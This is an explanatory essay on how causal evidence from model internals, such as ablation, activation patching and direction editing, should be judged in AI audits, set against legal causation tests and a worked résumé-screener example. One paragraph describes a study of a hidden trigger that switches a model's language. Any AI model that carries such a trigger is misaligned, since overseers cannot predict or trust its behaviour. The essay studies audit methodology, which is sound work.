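# What standard of causal evidence about model internals should count in AI audits

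## Audits, model internals and three different causal questions

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a claim or a standard. Most auditors have worked from outside, using public documents and tests of how a system responds to chosen inputs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, can also alter parts of a model while it runs and record what changes. A developer can use these results to tell an auditor that a particular part of the model caused a particular decision. An internal-mechanism claim is any statement that something inside a model produces, or produced, a given behaviour. Before relying on one, an auditor or regulator needs to know what "cause" means in the claim and what evidence would support it. Courts have long had to settle similar questions about human conduct, and auditors can compare the experiments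 against the legal tests that courts use.

### Who commissions an audit and what follows from it

Definitions of an audit differ in how much the auditor gets to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent outsiders to verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. That access can extend to model internals, depending on how much assurance the audit aims to give. They describe four levels of assurance and judge the upper two infeasible for now. The California law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an audit more narrowly. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that compliance with state law requires, where "internal" refers to a company's procedures rather than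 the inside of a network.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes internal audits, which an organisation's own team carries out to improve a product and check compliance, from external audits by independent firms, standards bodies, researchers or civil-society groups. Outsiders give internal audits little credence. The company being audited may still pay an external auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028, and allows them to pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. California will require auditors to register from 2029. A companion law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI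 auditors* (2026).

Some developers have made their own, limited audit commitments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic commits to roughly annual outside reviews, but these cover only procedure and do not have to assess whether its risk controls work. OpenAI promises outside stress tests of its safeguards but not an audit of whether it follows its own framework.

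An auditor's findings can inform a decision about release, a judgment on compliance or an inquiry into blame. Brundage and colleagues call for new reviews when a company releases a new model and after serious incidents. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Disputes over blame may end up in court. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday, which sells personnel software, must answer claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. A claim about a model component would serve a different purpose in each setting. Before release, auditors would need it to predict what the model will do, and after an incident they would need it to explain one event.

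### How a language model computes an output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. To do this, it looks up a long list of numbers for each input token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. At the word "she", for example, a head may bring in information from a name three lines earlier. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of small units called neurons that transforms the numbers at each position separately.

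In the usual design, heads and neurons do not overwrite what earlier layers computed. They add to it. Every position in the text has a running sum, known to researchers as the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that sum. Write x₀ for the starting list of numbers at one position, and aᵢ and mᵢ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer i add. After L layers the running sum is

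x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

The model computes its output from x_L. Because x_L is a sum, a researcher can look up what each part contributed. The terms are not independent, though, because each layer computes its contribution from the sum so far. A change in layer 3 can therefore alter what layer 20 and every other later layer contributes.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and change, such as an attention head, a neuron or a direction in the network's activations. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces while the model processes one input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe that in one sense we already have complete causal knowledge of a neural network, because its weights and activations fully account for every output, but we lack an explanation that people can follow.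 They add that researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with brains, economies or the weather.

### Experiments on inputs and on components

A behavioural test changes only a model's inputs and observes its outputs. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) put fourteen language models in the role of a hiring screener and gave each more than 24,000 paired postings, to see whether race or gender changed the response. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap moved from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and by 2026 the test found none. Such figures show that race made a difference to a model's decisions, but not what happened inside the model between the résumé and the decision.

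A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers interpret as representing a concept. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a concept such as gender may correspond to a direction in that space that involves many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carries out a task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a circuit as a part of the network that someone hypothesises to implement a behaviour.

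A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict an applicant's gender from the activations in layer 20, the information is present there. This result is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs or to its value on another input, and then observes what the model does. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies ablation to hiring by removing directions that correlated with race and gender from four models while they assessed candidates. Measured bias fell below 2.4 per cent in all four and usually below 1 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because removing the directions changed the decisions. However,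 it applies to rates over many candidates and does not show why any one candidate was rejected.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a chosen other input. Take two versions of a résumé, A without a gap in employment and B with one. The experimenter runs the model on A, records the activation of component k, then runs the model on B with the recorded activation in its place. With F for whatever the experimenter measures at the output, the effect of the patch is

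Δ(k) = F(B, with k's activation from A) − F(B).

A large Δ(k), in either direction, counts as evidence that k carries some of the difference between the two résumés. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of inputs can change the result, and that the choice of F, such as raw scores or probabilities, can reverse the ranking of components. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat patching and ablation as ways of measuring the same general quantity, the indirect effect. This is how much an output measure changes when an experimenter sets an intermediate part of the network to a value it would not otherwise have taken. They add that different replacement values will identify different components as important.

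Steering means adding or suppressing a feature in a model's activations to see whether behaviour changes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers steered models' activations along a direction they associate with expertise, which changed how often the models chose to hire. This shows that the direction can influence hiring decisions, but not how much it does so in an ordinary run without steering.

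### A résumé screener and three questions about cause

A simple case helps to keep apart the claims that people make with the word "cause". Suppose that an employer buys screening software from a developer. A language model in the software processes each application, and a final step turns the running sum into a single number, the rejection score. Write s for the score, t for a fixed threshold, b for a baseline that is the same for everyone, and c₁ to cₙ for the contributions of the components. Then

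s = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

and the software rejects the applicant when s passes t. An applicant receives a rejection and complains. The developer tells the auditor that one component caused it.

Read literally, the developer's claim is about a component and an output, so experiments on the network provide direct evidence about it. But the claim is ambiguous because the software has two outputs, a score and a decision. A component can raise the score substantially without changing the decision if the score would have passed the threshold anyway. An audit report has to state which output it means.

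Whether the rejection harmed the applicant is a different question, and the evidence for it is in the employer's files. If the employer had already filled the post, the applicant did not lose a job because of the rejection, whatever happened inside the model. A recruiter who read every application regardless of its score might also have rejected this one.

The applicant's lawyer will ask a different causal question, which is whether the developer's conduct caused the loss. Conduct means what people at the company did or failed to do, such as choosing the training data or leaving out a test for bias. If they left out a test that would have found nothing, the omission made no difference to the applicant, even if the software rejected her for a bad reason. Conversely, a court could trace the loss to a careless choice of training data without anyone having identified the component responsible.

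Statutes can fail to separate these questions. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk, in outline, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars in damage. That wording concerns the developer's activities, but an exception in the same definition concerns the link between the model and the harm. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute. Neither clause mentions the model's internals.

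People's judgments of cause also depend on how a system is divided into parts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines how people assign causal responsibility when AI plays a part in a harm. When the researchers presented the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that acts on its behalf, participants judged the acting part to be more of a cause. These were parts of a product, not of a neural network, but an audit report that names a component could similarly lead readers to a conclusion about who is to blame.

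### What the law's tests can lend to the study of models

Courts developed their tests of causation to answer the question about conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law uses causation mainly to assign responsibility to actors who harm others, especially in criminal law and in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs.

The leading legal test of causation, the but-for test, compares what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's act. The same comparison can be made when the candidate cause is not a person. Mueller and colleagues start from this idea, in the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, and arrive at the indirect effect. The comparison is in one respect easier to make for a network than for a person, because an experimenter can rerun the model with one component changed and everything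 upstream held the same, while a court has to reconstruct what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently.

The legal rules on causation partly reflect reasons for holding people responsible, and those reasons do not carry over to model internals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the values a legal doctrine serves help determine what "cause" means in it. A person who merely fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable, even if stepping in would have prevented it, unless a special relation or undertaking gave them a duty to act. A later actor who intervenes voluntarily and with great culpability can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. A person who intended a consequence can be liable for it even if it would otherwise be too remote.

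These rules do not apply to a network, because its components have no duties and do not act voluntarily. If a component fails to lower the rejection score, its contribution of zero can be treated like any other value. If a later head amplifies an earlier one, the earlier head still counts as a cause. An auditor who borrows a legal test therefore has to check whether a given rule follows from the logic of causation or from a view about what people owe each other.

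### Factual cause and proximate cause

Lawyers make a similar division. To hold someone liable for a harm, a court ordinarily has to find that their conduct was both a factual cause, meaning that it in fact brought the harm about, and a "proximate" or "legal" cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused, for religious reasons, the treatment that could have saved her. The stabbing was a factual cause, because she would not have died without it. The question of proximate cause is whether the attacker should answer for her death, given her refusal. Theorists dispute whether questions of proximate cause concern causation at all or only policy.

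American legal scholars have tried to make the split clearer by renaming the second half. The latest Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, calls it "scope of liability", according to a casebook on H2O, a platform for openly licensed law textbooks. The Restatement's basic rule limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. H2O's *Scope of the Risk* reproduces a passage from *Paroline v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision, saying that the requirement is meant to rule out liability where the link between conduct and result is so thin that the result is better described as chance.

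Only factual cause has a counterpart inside a model. The Restatement's rule applies to conduct that was wrongful because of some risk, and an attention head does not engage in conduct. Foreseeability has no counterpart for the same reason. A developer can be at fault for not foreseeing what a head would do, but that is a fact about the developer rather than about the model's internals.

Without proximate cause, the test for causation is too broad. The step that turns words into numbers is a factual cause of every rejection the screener issues, because there would be no score without it, but naming it would tell an auditor nothing. Courts use proximate cause to discard links like this. Interpretability researchers need other grounds, and Mueller and colleagues propose that a good explanation should use as little of the network as possible, hold over a wide range of inputs, account for the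 behaviour in question and little else, and stay faithful to the original model. They note that anyone could otherwise explain everything by pointing to the whole network. Researchers can use these criteria to judge explanations, but a component that meets all of them is still only a cause of an output.

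## The but-for test and the removal of a component

Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* gives the standard American wording of the but-for test. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". The conduct does not have to be the only cause. According to the drafters' comment, other causes make no difference, whether innocent or wrongful, known or unknown, as long as the harm also depended on this conduct.

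In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a case about employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described the but-for test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court gave the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits another who failed to signal a turn. Both mistakes are but-for causes of the crash. A developer therefore cannot disprove that one component caused a rejection by showing that another component did too. The test fails when a second cause would have been enough by itself, and the Restatement supplements it for such cases.

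Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, divides a careful but-for inquiry into four steps, and each has a counterpart in an experiment on a network. His example is a speeding motorist who hits a pedestrian and argues that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed.

| Step | In court | In the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the outcome | The pedestrian's injury | The rejection |
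| Identify the candidate cause | The speeding | Component k's activation |
| Correct it and change nothing else | The same drive at a safe speed | The same run with a different activation for k |
| Compare | The jury judges whether the injury would probably have happened | The experimenter reads the new score |

### One formula for ablation and patching

The patching formula works for any replacement value. With x for the application, v for the value that replaces component k's activation, and F for the rejection score, it becomes

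Δ(k, v) = F(x, with k set to v) − F(x).

Ablation and activation patching both fit this formula and differ only in v.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates patching with subject-verb agreement. A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". The experimenter runs the model on the singular phrase, replaces one component's activation with its activation from the plural phrase, and measures how much the probability of "are" rises relative to "is". A large rise suggests that the component helps to convey whether the subject is singular or plural.

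Researchers often run the swap in the opposite direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, concerns a model that switches from English to French after a certain sequence of tokens. The researchers replaced that trigger with noise, and the model went back to English. They then restored one component's activation from the triggered run and measured how far the output moved back towards French. This tests whether the component can bring the behaviour back when the trigger is gone, but not whether the behaviour would have stopped without the component.

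Robertson draws the same distinction. People consider what is sufficient when they make predictions, such as whether they have enough fuel to reach the next petrol station, but consider what was necessary when they assign causes after the event. For example, "Did I wake you?" means "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?" He holds that factual cause in tort is always judged in hindsight. An auditor investigating a rejection should therefore start from the applicant's own run and remove a component. Before release, when the auditor wants to know what could produce bad rejections, the restoring experiment is also useful.

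### The missing life buoy

Courts can rarely rerun events, and in one well-known case this decided the outcome. The captain of a barge moored in Brooklyn, who could not swim, fell into the water after a tug bumped the barge. His wife saw him about ten feet away with his hands up and ran to the cabin for a line, but when she came back he had disappeared. A jury found the railroad that owned the barge negligent for not equipping it with life-preservers.

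In *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad*, Circuit Judge Ward (1920) reversed the judgment against the railroad. He reasoned that life belts would have been useless because people put them on before they enter the water, so the case depended on whether a life buoy would have saved the captain. Nobody had shown that his wife would have reached a buoy sooner than she reached the line, that she would have thrown it within his grasp, that he would have seized it, or that it would have kept him afloat. Ward concluded that the jury had been left to "pure conjecture and speculation".

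An auditor of the screener does not need to make such a chain of guesses about the network itself if the developer has kept the exact model and the application, because the auditor can rerun them. Mueller notes that other theories of causation are appealing partly because it is difficult to observe what would have happened otherwise, as in clinical trials, but that such comparisons are easy to obtain in neural networks.

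This advantage extends only to the network's output. The auditor would still have to reconstruct what a recruiter would have done with a lower score, much as the court had to reconstruct what the wife would have done.

### What takes the component's place

The but-for test has another problem, which rerunning the model does not solve. Imagining a world without something requires deciding what takes its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a defendant who destroys a life preserver that a drowning sailor later needs. Without that act, the life preserver might be hanging on its hook, or the heavy seas might have destroyed it instead, and the test gives a different answer in each case.

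In tort law, the defendant's duty usually determines which alternative conduct the but-for test uses for comparison. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, describe a driver who hits a child at 65 miles per hour in a 25 zone. If he had been driving at 70, he might still have hit the child. If he had been driving at 25, he would have stopped in time. Courts use 25 for the comparison because it was the speed limit, a choice that the concept of causation alone doesn't determine.

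People who disagree about the duty can apply the same test to the same facts and reach opposite results. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann find this in *Bostock*. The majority compared a gay man with a woman also attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, so his sex was a but-for cause of the firing. Justice Alito, in dissent, compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, so on that comparison his sex made no difference.

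The choice of v raises the same problem inside a model. Suppose that the screener rejects anyone with a score above 0, and that it gives an applicant with a career gap a score of +0.8. An experimenter tries three replacements for component k:

| Value given to k | Score | Effect Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actual value | +0.8 | none | Reject |
| Zero | +0.5 | −0.3 | Reject |
| Its average over many applicants | −0.1 | −0.9 | Do not reject |
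| Its value on a matched résumé without the gap | −0.4 | −1.2 | Do not reject |

k is not a but-for cause of the rejection when it is replaced with zero, but it is with either of the other replacements, and none of these experiments contains a mistake. If we assume that k affects the score only through its own term in the sum, it added 0.3 to this applicant's score, whereas it lowers the average applicant's score by 0.6 and would have lowered hers by 0.9 without the gap. Zero is not a neutral value for this component, because it is closer to k's effect on her score than to its average effect.

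Zeroing k is like imagining that the motorist never drove. It is relevant to remedies because it tests whether the applicant would still have been rejected if a regulator had ordered the developer to disable this component. It is a poor basis for blame, because nobody expects the screener to run with a part missing. Mueller adds that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled choice unless the unit normally rests at zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for examining models that give texts a single score, also warns that zeroing a component puts the network in a state outside its normal range.

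Replacing k's output with its average tests whether the software would have rejected her if k had responded to her as it does to a typical applicant. This suits a complaint that something in her file counted against her, though she doesn't know what. It can't show that the gap counted against her. The experimenter also has to choose whom to average over, such as all applicants or only the qualified ones. Whichever group is chosen, the average may be a value that never occurs. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a point they never occupy.

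Patching from the matched résumé comes closest to the usual legal question. If the law or the employer's policy forbids penalising career gaps, that duty determines which comparison to make, just as the speed limit does for the driver. But this patch tests only the effect of the gap that passes through k, because the other components still process a résumé with a gap. To find out whether the gap mattered at all, the auditor can edit the résumé and rerun the whole model, which is a behavioural test.

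Someone also has to write the matched résumé. Filling the gap with two years of work gives the applicant more experience, while moving her graduation date to close the gap makes her a more recent graduate. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that constructing such pairs is subjective and takes ingenuity, and that suitable pairs may not exist for some tasks. A developer's claim that k caused the rejection is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the replacement, for example "k's value on the same résumé with the gap filled by similar work".

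Li and Janson also measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a model's performance. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" occurs when the new value gives later layers false information, either by making one input look like another or by contradicting what the other components convey. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage over a whole task. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using sentences about two people in which the model had to supply the right name.

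For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0 per cent as much as using its average, and 17.7 per cent as much as using its value on a random other input. Most of the damage measured by these standard methods therefore came from the replacement rather than the loss of the component's information. This is one small model and one task, but it is enough to make an ablation figure hard to interpret on its own. Li and Janson's best constant doesn't settle a dispute about one applicant either, since they choose it for performance across many inputs.

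### Causes that every outcome needs

The but-for test counts too many things as causes. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, so the test counts both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that were probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, including timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. In the screener, the test likewise counts the layers that every output needs as causes of any particular output.

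A matched comparison removes some of these. If k has the same activation on both résumés, the patch changes nothing and Δ is zero, just as oxygen cannot explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not. Very broad components still pass the test. If the experimenter replaces the entire running sum at layer 10, at every position, the model produces the other résumé's score exactly. The running sum is therefore a but-for cause of any score difference between two applicants, but the result does not show where in the network that difference arises.

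Researchers use controls to deal with this, and the choice of control matters a great deal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five language models for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They zeroed each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of components of the same size and types:

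necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the result was clearly positive on five of the six tasks. An auditor who saw only this would correctly conclude that the circuits were important causes. Li and Subramani then zeroed the circuits they had found for other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their components, largely the same MLP blocks, and were necessary for each task mainly because they were necessary for all of them.

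Patching also needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes patching attention heads with activations from a prompt that followed a certain rule. As controls, the researchers repeated the patch using a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and patched an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. They credited the circuit with an effect only if the original patch outperformed both controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control, along with ablation and tests on prompts not used to form the hypothesis.

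For the screener, a useful control would patch in k's activation from a résumé that still has the gap but lists different hobbies. If that patch also brings the score below 0, the developer can't attribute the result to the gap. The auditor could also patch randomly chosen components of the same type from the résumé without the gap. A component that fails these controls may still be a but-for cause of the rejection, but it doesn't explain why this applicant did worse than someone without a gap.

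### The speeding and not the driving

Tort law has another way to narrow the test, which legal writers call aspect causation. When a speeding motorist has an accident, the trip is a but-for cause, but driving is lawful. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues that the causal question must concern the wrongful aspect of the conduct, such as the excess speed, and not the conduct as a whole. He reports that courts require this, although parts of the earlier Restatements were worded more loosely.

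Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann describe a case where the two versions give different results. A drug company breaches its duty to make childproof bottles, and a child throws one of its bottles at another child's face. Without the bottle there would have been no injury, but a childproof bottle would have caused the same injury, so the company's breach of duty was not a cause.

Replacing a whole component resembles the question about the bottle. An attention head may respond to a career gap, to total years of work and to the layout of the page, and a patch changes all of these responses at once. To isolate one of them, an experimenter can edit a single direction. Li and Janson count a direction in activation space as a component in its own right, so the same formula for Δ applies. Let a be the component's activation, u a direction of length 1 that researchers associate with career gaps, and r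 the amount of that feature the experimenter wants. The edited activation is

a′ = a + (r − a·u)u,

where a·u measures how much of the feature a contains. If a is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then a·u is 2. Setting r to 0.5 gives a′ = (1.1, −0.2), which contains 0.5 of the feature and is otherwise the same as a. Setting r to 0 removes the feature. Setting it to the amount on the matched résumé patches the feature alone. The experiment that removed race and gender directions from hiring models was an edit of this kind.

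Suppose patching all of k brings the score from +0.8 to −0.4, as before, but patching only its gap direction brings it to +0.2. The component is then a but-for cause of the rejection, but its response to the gap, as far as u captures it, is not. The rest of the change may come from the two extra years of work on the matched résumé. A developer who reported only the result of patching all of k would have shown only that the component caused the rejection, which is like showing that the bottle caused the injury.

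This depends on u representing only career gaps, and an edit can change the output for the wrong reason. Finer components may also be less consistent across examples. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead of heads and blocks, each task depended far more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits, but the neurons changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and blocks. Single neurons are not the same as directions, but Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from features also fail to be both task-specific and consistent across examples.

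### Chains of dependence

Developers may also explain a rejection as a chain in which an early component affected a later one, and the later one affected the score. This does not by itself show that the early component affected the score. Mueller illustrates why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. Yet the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

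The screener could contain the same pattern. Suppose an early head detects a career gap and adds 0.5 to the rejection score. Its output also activates a later component, which detects the words "parental leave" and subtracts 0.5. The rest of the model contributes −0.2, so the total is −0.2 and the applicant passes. Removing the later component raises the score to +0.3, and the software rejects her. Removing the early head eliminates both effects, so the score stays at −0.2 and she still passes. Her passing therefore depends on the later component, and that component's effect depends on the early head, but her passing does not depend on the early head.

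Mueller expects such breaks to be normal in neural networks. Many neurons influence each later neuron, so a single one can rarely fix the later neuron's value. Many routes also bypass any intermediate neuron, and their number grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Dependence passes along the chain when all the information has to go through one point, such as the complete running sum at the end of a layer, but that is too large a unit to explain much. A developer who claims that an early component caused a rejection should therefore change that component and report what happens to the final score.

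A component that fails this test can still be part of the explanation. Mueller examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists that other researchers had found in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One important feature had no apparent cause in the circuit, because the search had kept only components that affected the final output. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome, he found earlier features that detected particular numbers. These fed into features for sequences of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

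## Concurrent causes, backup components and the NESS test

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest fire with two possible causes. Lightning strikes just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone.

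In a case of preemption, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Halpern repeats a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw also fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. Both patterns can arise among the components of a model, and an auditor who removes components one at a time may find no cause of a rejection.

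### How courts treat several causes at once

Section 27 of the Restatement covers cases like the forest fire. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how courts treat this pattern and several others. The table pairs each pattern with a small version of the résumé screener. In every version, the components respond to a gap in employment and contribute nothing otherwise, and the software rejects anyone who scores above 0.

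| Pattern | Contributions | Score | Whom courts hold liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A = 1, B = 1 | A + B − 1.5 = 0.5 | Both actors |
| Either enough | A = 2, B = 2 | min(A + B, 2) − 1 = 1 | Both actors |
| Any two of three enough | A = B = C = 1 | A + B + C − 1.5 = 1.5 | All three actors |
| One large, one small | A = 2, B = 0.5 | A + B − 1 = 1.5 | The large contributor always, the small one inconsistently |
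| One operates, one stands by | A = 2, B = 0 (but 2 if A is silent) | min(A + B, 2) − 1 = 1 | Only the actor whose act operated |

When both components are needed, removing either brings the score to −0.5 and the applicant passes. The but-for test works here, and courts can hold each actor liable for the whole harm.

The expression min(A + B, 2) means the smaller of A + B and 2, so in the "either enough" network the two components together never count for more than 2. Removing A leaves the score at min(2, 2) − 1 = 1, so neither the score nor the decision changes. The same is true of removing B. Removing both lowers the score to −1, and the applicant passes.

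If three components each add 1, removing one lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5. The software still rejects her, but an experimenter who reads the score can see that the component contributed. Removing any two lowers the score to −0.5.

In the standby network, B becomes active only when there is a gap and A is inactive. Removing A therefore activates B, and the score stays at 1. An ablation gives the same result as in the "either enough" network, but here only A was active in the original run.

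Courts almost always hold an actor liable even if the other sufficient cause was a natural event, such as an avalanche. The same reasoning applies to components that respond to different things. Suppose A responds to the gap and B to the lack of a licence that the job requires, and either is enough for a rejection. The missing licence doesn't stop A from being a cause of the rejection, though it bears on whether the applicant lost anything by being rejected.

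Courts treat omissions differently, mostly imposing no liability when either of two omissions would have been enough on its own. For example, if a developer never runs a bias test and the employer never reads the developer's test reports, either omission alone would let a fault through. This exception does not apply to components, which have no duties.

### The NESS test

Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test gives a general reason for counting both the lightning and the match as causes. In the wording that Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, a cause is a condition "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". In other words, some set of conditions that really existed was enough to bring about the outcome, but would not have been enough without this one. A condition can pass this test even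 if the outcome did not depend on it.

In the "either enough" network, A = 2 guarantees a score of 1 however much B adds. A is therefore sufficient by itself, and it is necessary to the set that contains only A. The same holds for B, so both are causes. With three components, A and B together guarantee at least 0.5, but B alone guarantees only −0.5, so A is necessary to the set containing A and B. By symmetry, all three components are causes. In the standby network, A passes the NESS test, but B fails because it was not active and so belongs to no set of existing conditions.

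The case of the large and small components is harder. B's 0.5 is not needed alongside A, because A is enough on its own to cause a rejection. But a researcher can often divide a component into smaller ones. If A consists of four parts that add 0.5 each, then B and two of these parts give a score of 0.5 and a rejection, while the two parts alone give a score of 0 and she passes. B is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. Whether B counts as a cause therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides A, and nothing in the network determines the right division.

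The standby network also shows why Wright had to specify what kind of sufficiency he meant. The gap and B's wiring logically guarantee the rejection, because either A is active and produces it, or A is silent and B produces it. If logical sufficiency were enough, B's wiring would be a cause of a rejection in which B did nothing. Beckers explains that Wright excludes this by distinguishing lawful sufficiency, where the outcome follows through a chain of logical implications, from causal sufficiency, where it follows through causal laws whose conditions were actually met. In the original run, the conditions for B to raise the score were not met, so B's wiring does not count as a cause.

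### Halpern's objection and the structural-model definition

Halpern objects that definitions like this leave readers to interpret the English, including what counts as a "sufficient condition". The objection matters for real networks because hundreds of other components might lower the score, whereas the small examples assume that none do. A = 2 therefore guarantees the outcome only if the set also includes what those components were doing. A set that includes the whole network is certainly sufficient, but asking whether A is necessary to it just repeats the but-for test, so someone has to decide which components to leave out.

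The definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005 makes this choice explicit. It starts from a structural model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. For a neural network, the components are the variables and the network's own computations supply the equations. In outline, A's activation caused the rejection if three conditions hold:

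- A had that activation, and the software did reject the applicant.
- Some setting of other components makes the decision depend on A. Under this setting A's original activation must still produce the rejection. It must also do so if only some of those components take the new setting, or if components between A and the output keep their original values.
- No smaller part of the proposed cause meets these conditions by itself.

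In the "either enough" network, the experimenter sets B to 0. The score is 1 with A at 2 and −1 with A at 0, so A is a cause, and the same reasoning makes B a cause. In the standby network, the experimenter holds B at its original value of 0 and removes A. The score falls to −1, so A is again a cause. B fails the test because the decision depends on B only when A is removed, and B's original value of 0 does not produce a rejection then. Researchers can run these experiments because they only have to change one component while holding another at a chosen value.

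Halpern stresses that what counts as a cause depends on the causal model. If the model of the bottle includes only the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. Distinguishing them requires a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. He compares this to evidence in court about which side of a body a bullet entered. In the screener, the equivalent evidence is B's activation during the original run, so an auditor needs a recording of it or a way to rerun the screener exactly. A developer who treats the layer containing both A and B as a single component would find that removing it changes the decision, but couldn't tell whether A or B had operated.

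Halpern also defines a degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote matters, so each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each has a degree of 1. In the "either enough" network, A and B each have a degree of 1/2. In the standby network, A has a degree of 1, because keeping B at the value it already had doesn't count as a change. A component can therefore have full responsibility on this measure even if removing it doesn't change the outcome.

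Equations alone do not always give a sensible answer. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The equations have the same form as those for the forest fire, so the antidote counts as a cause of the man's survival. To avoid this, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock ranked situations by how normal they are and excluded comparisons with situations less normal than the actual one. Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim. A developer could dismiss an inconvenient component in the same way, unless the audit report states which settings of the other components were allowed and why.

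### Backup heads in a small language model

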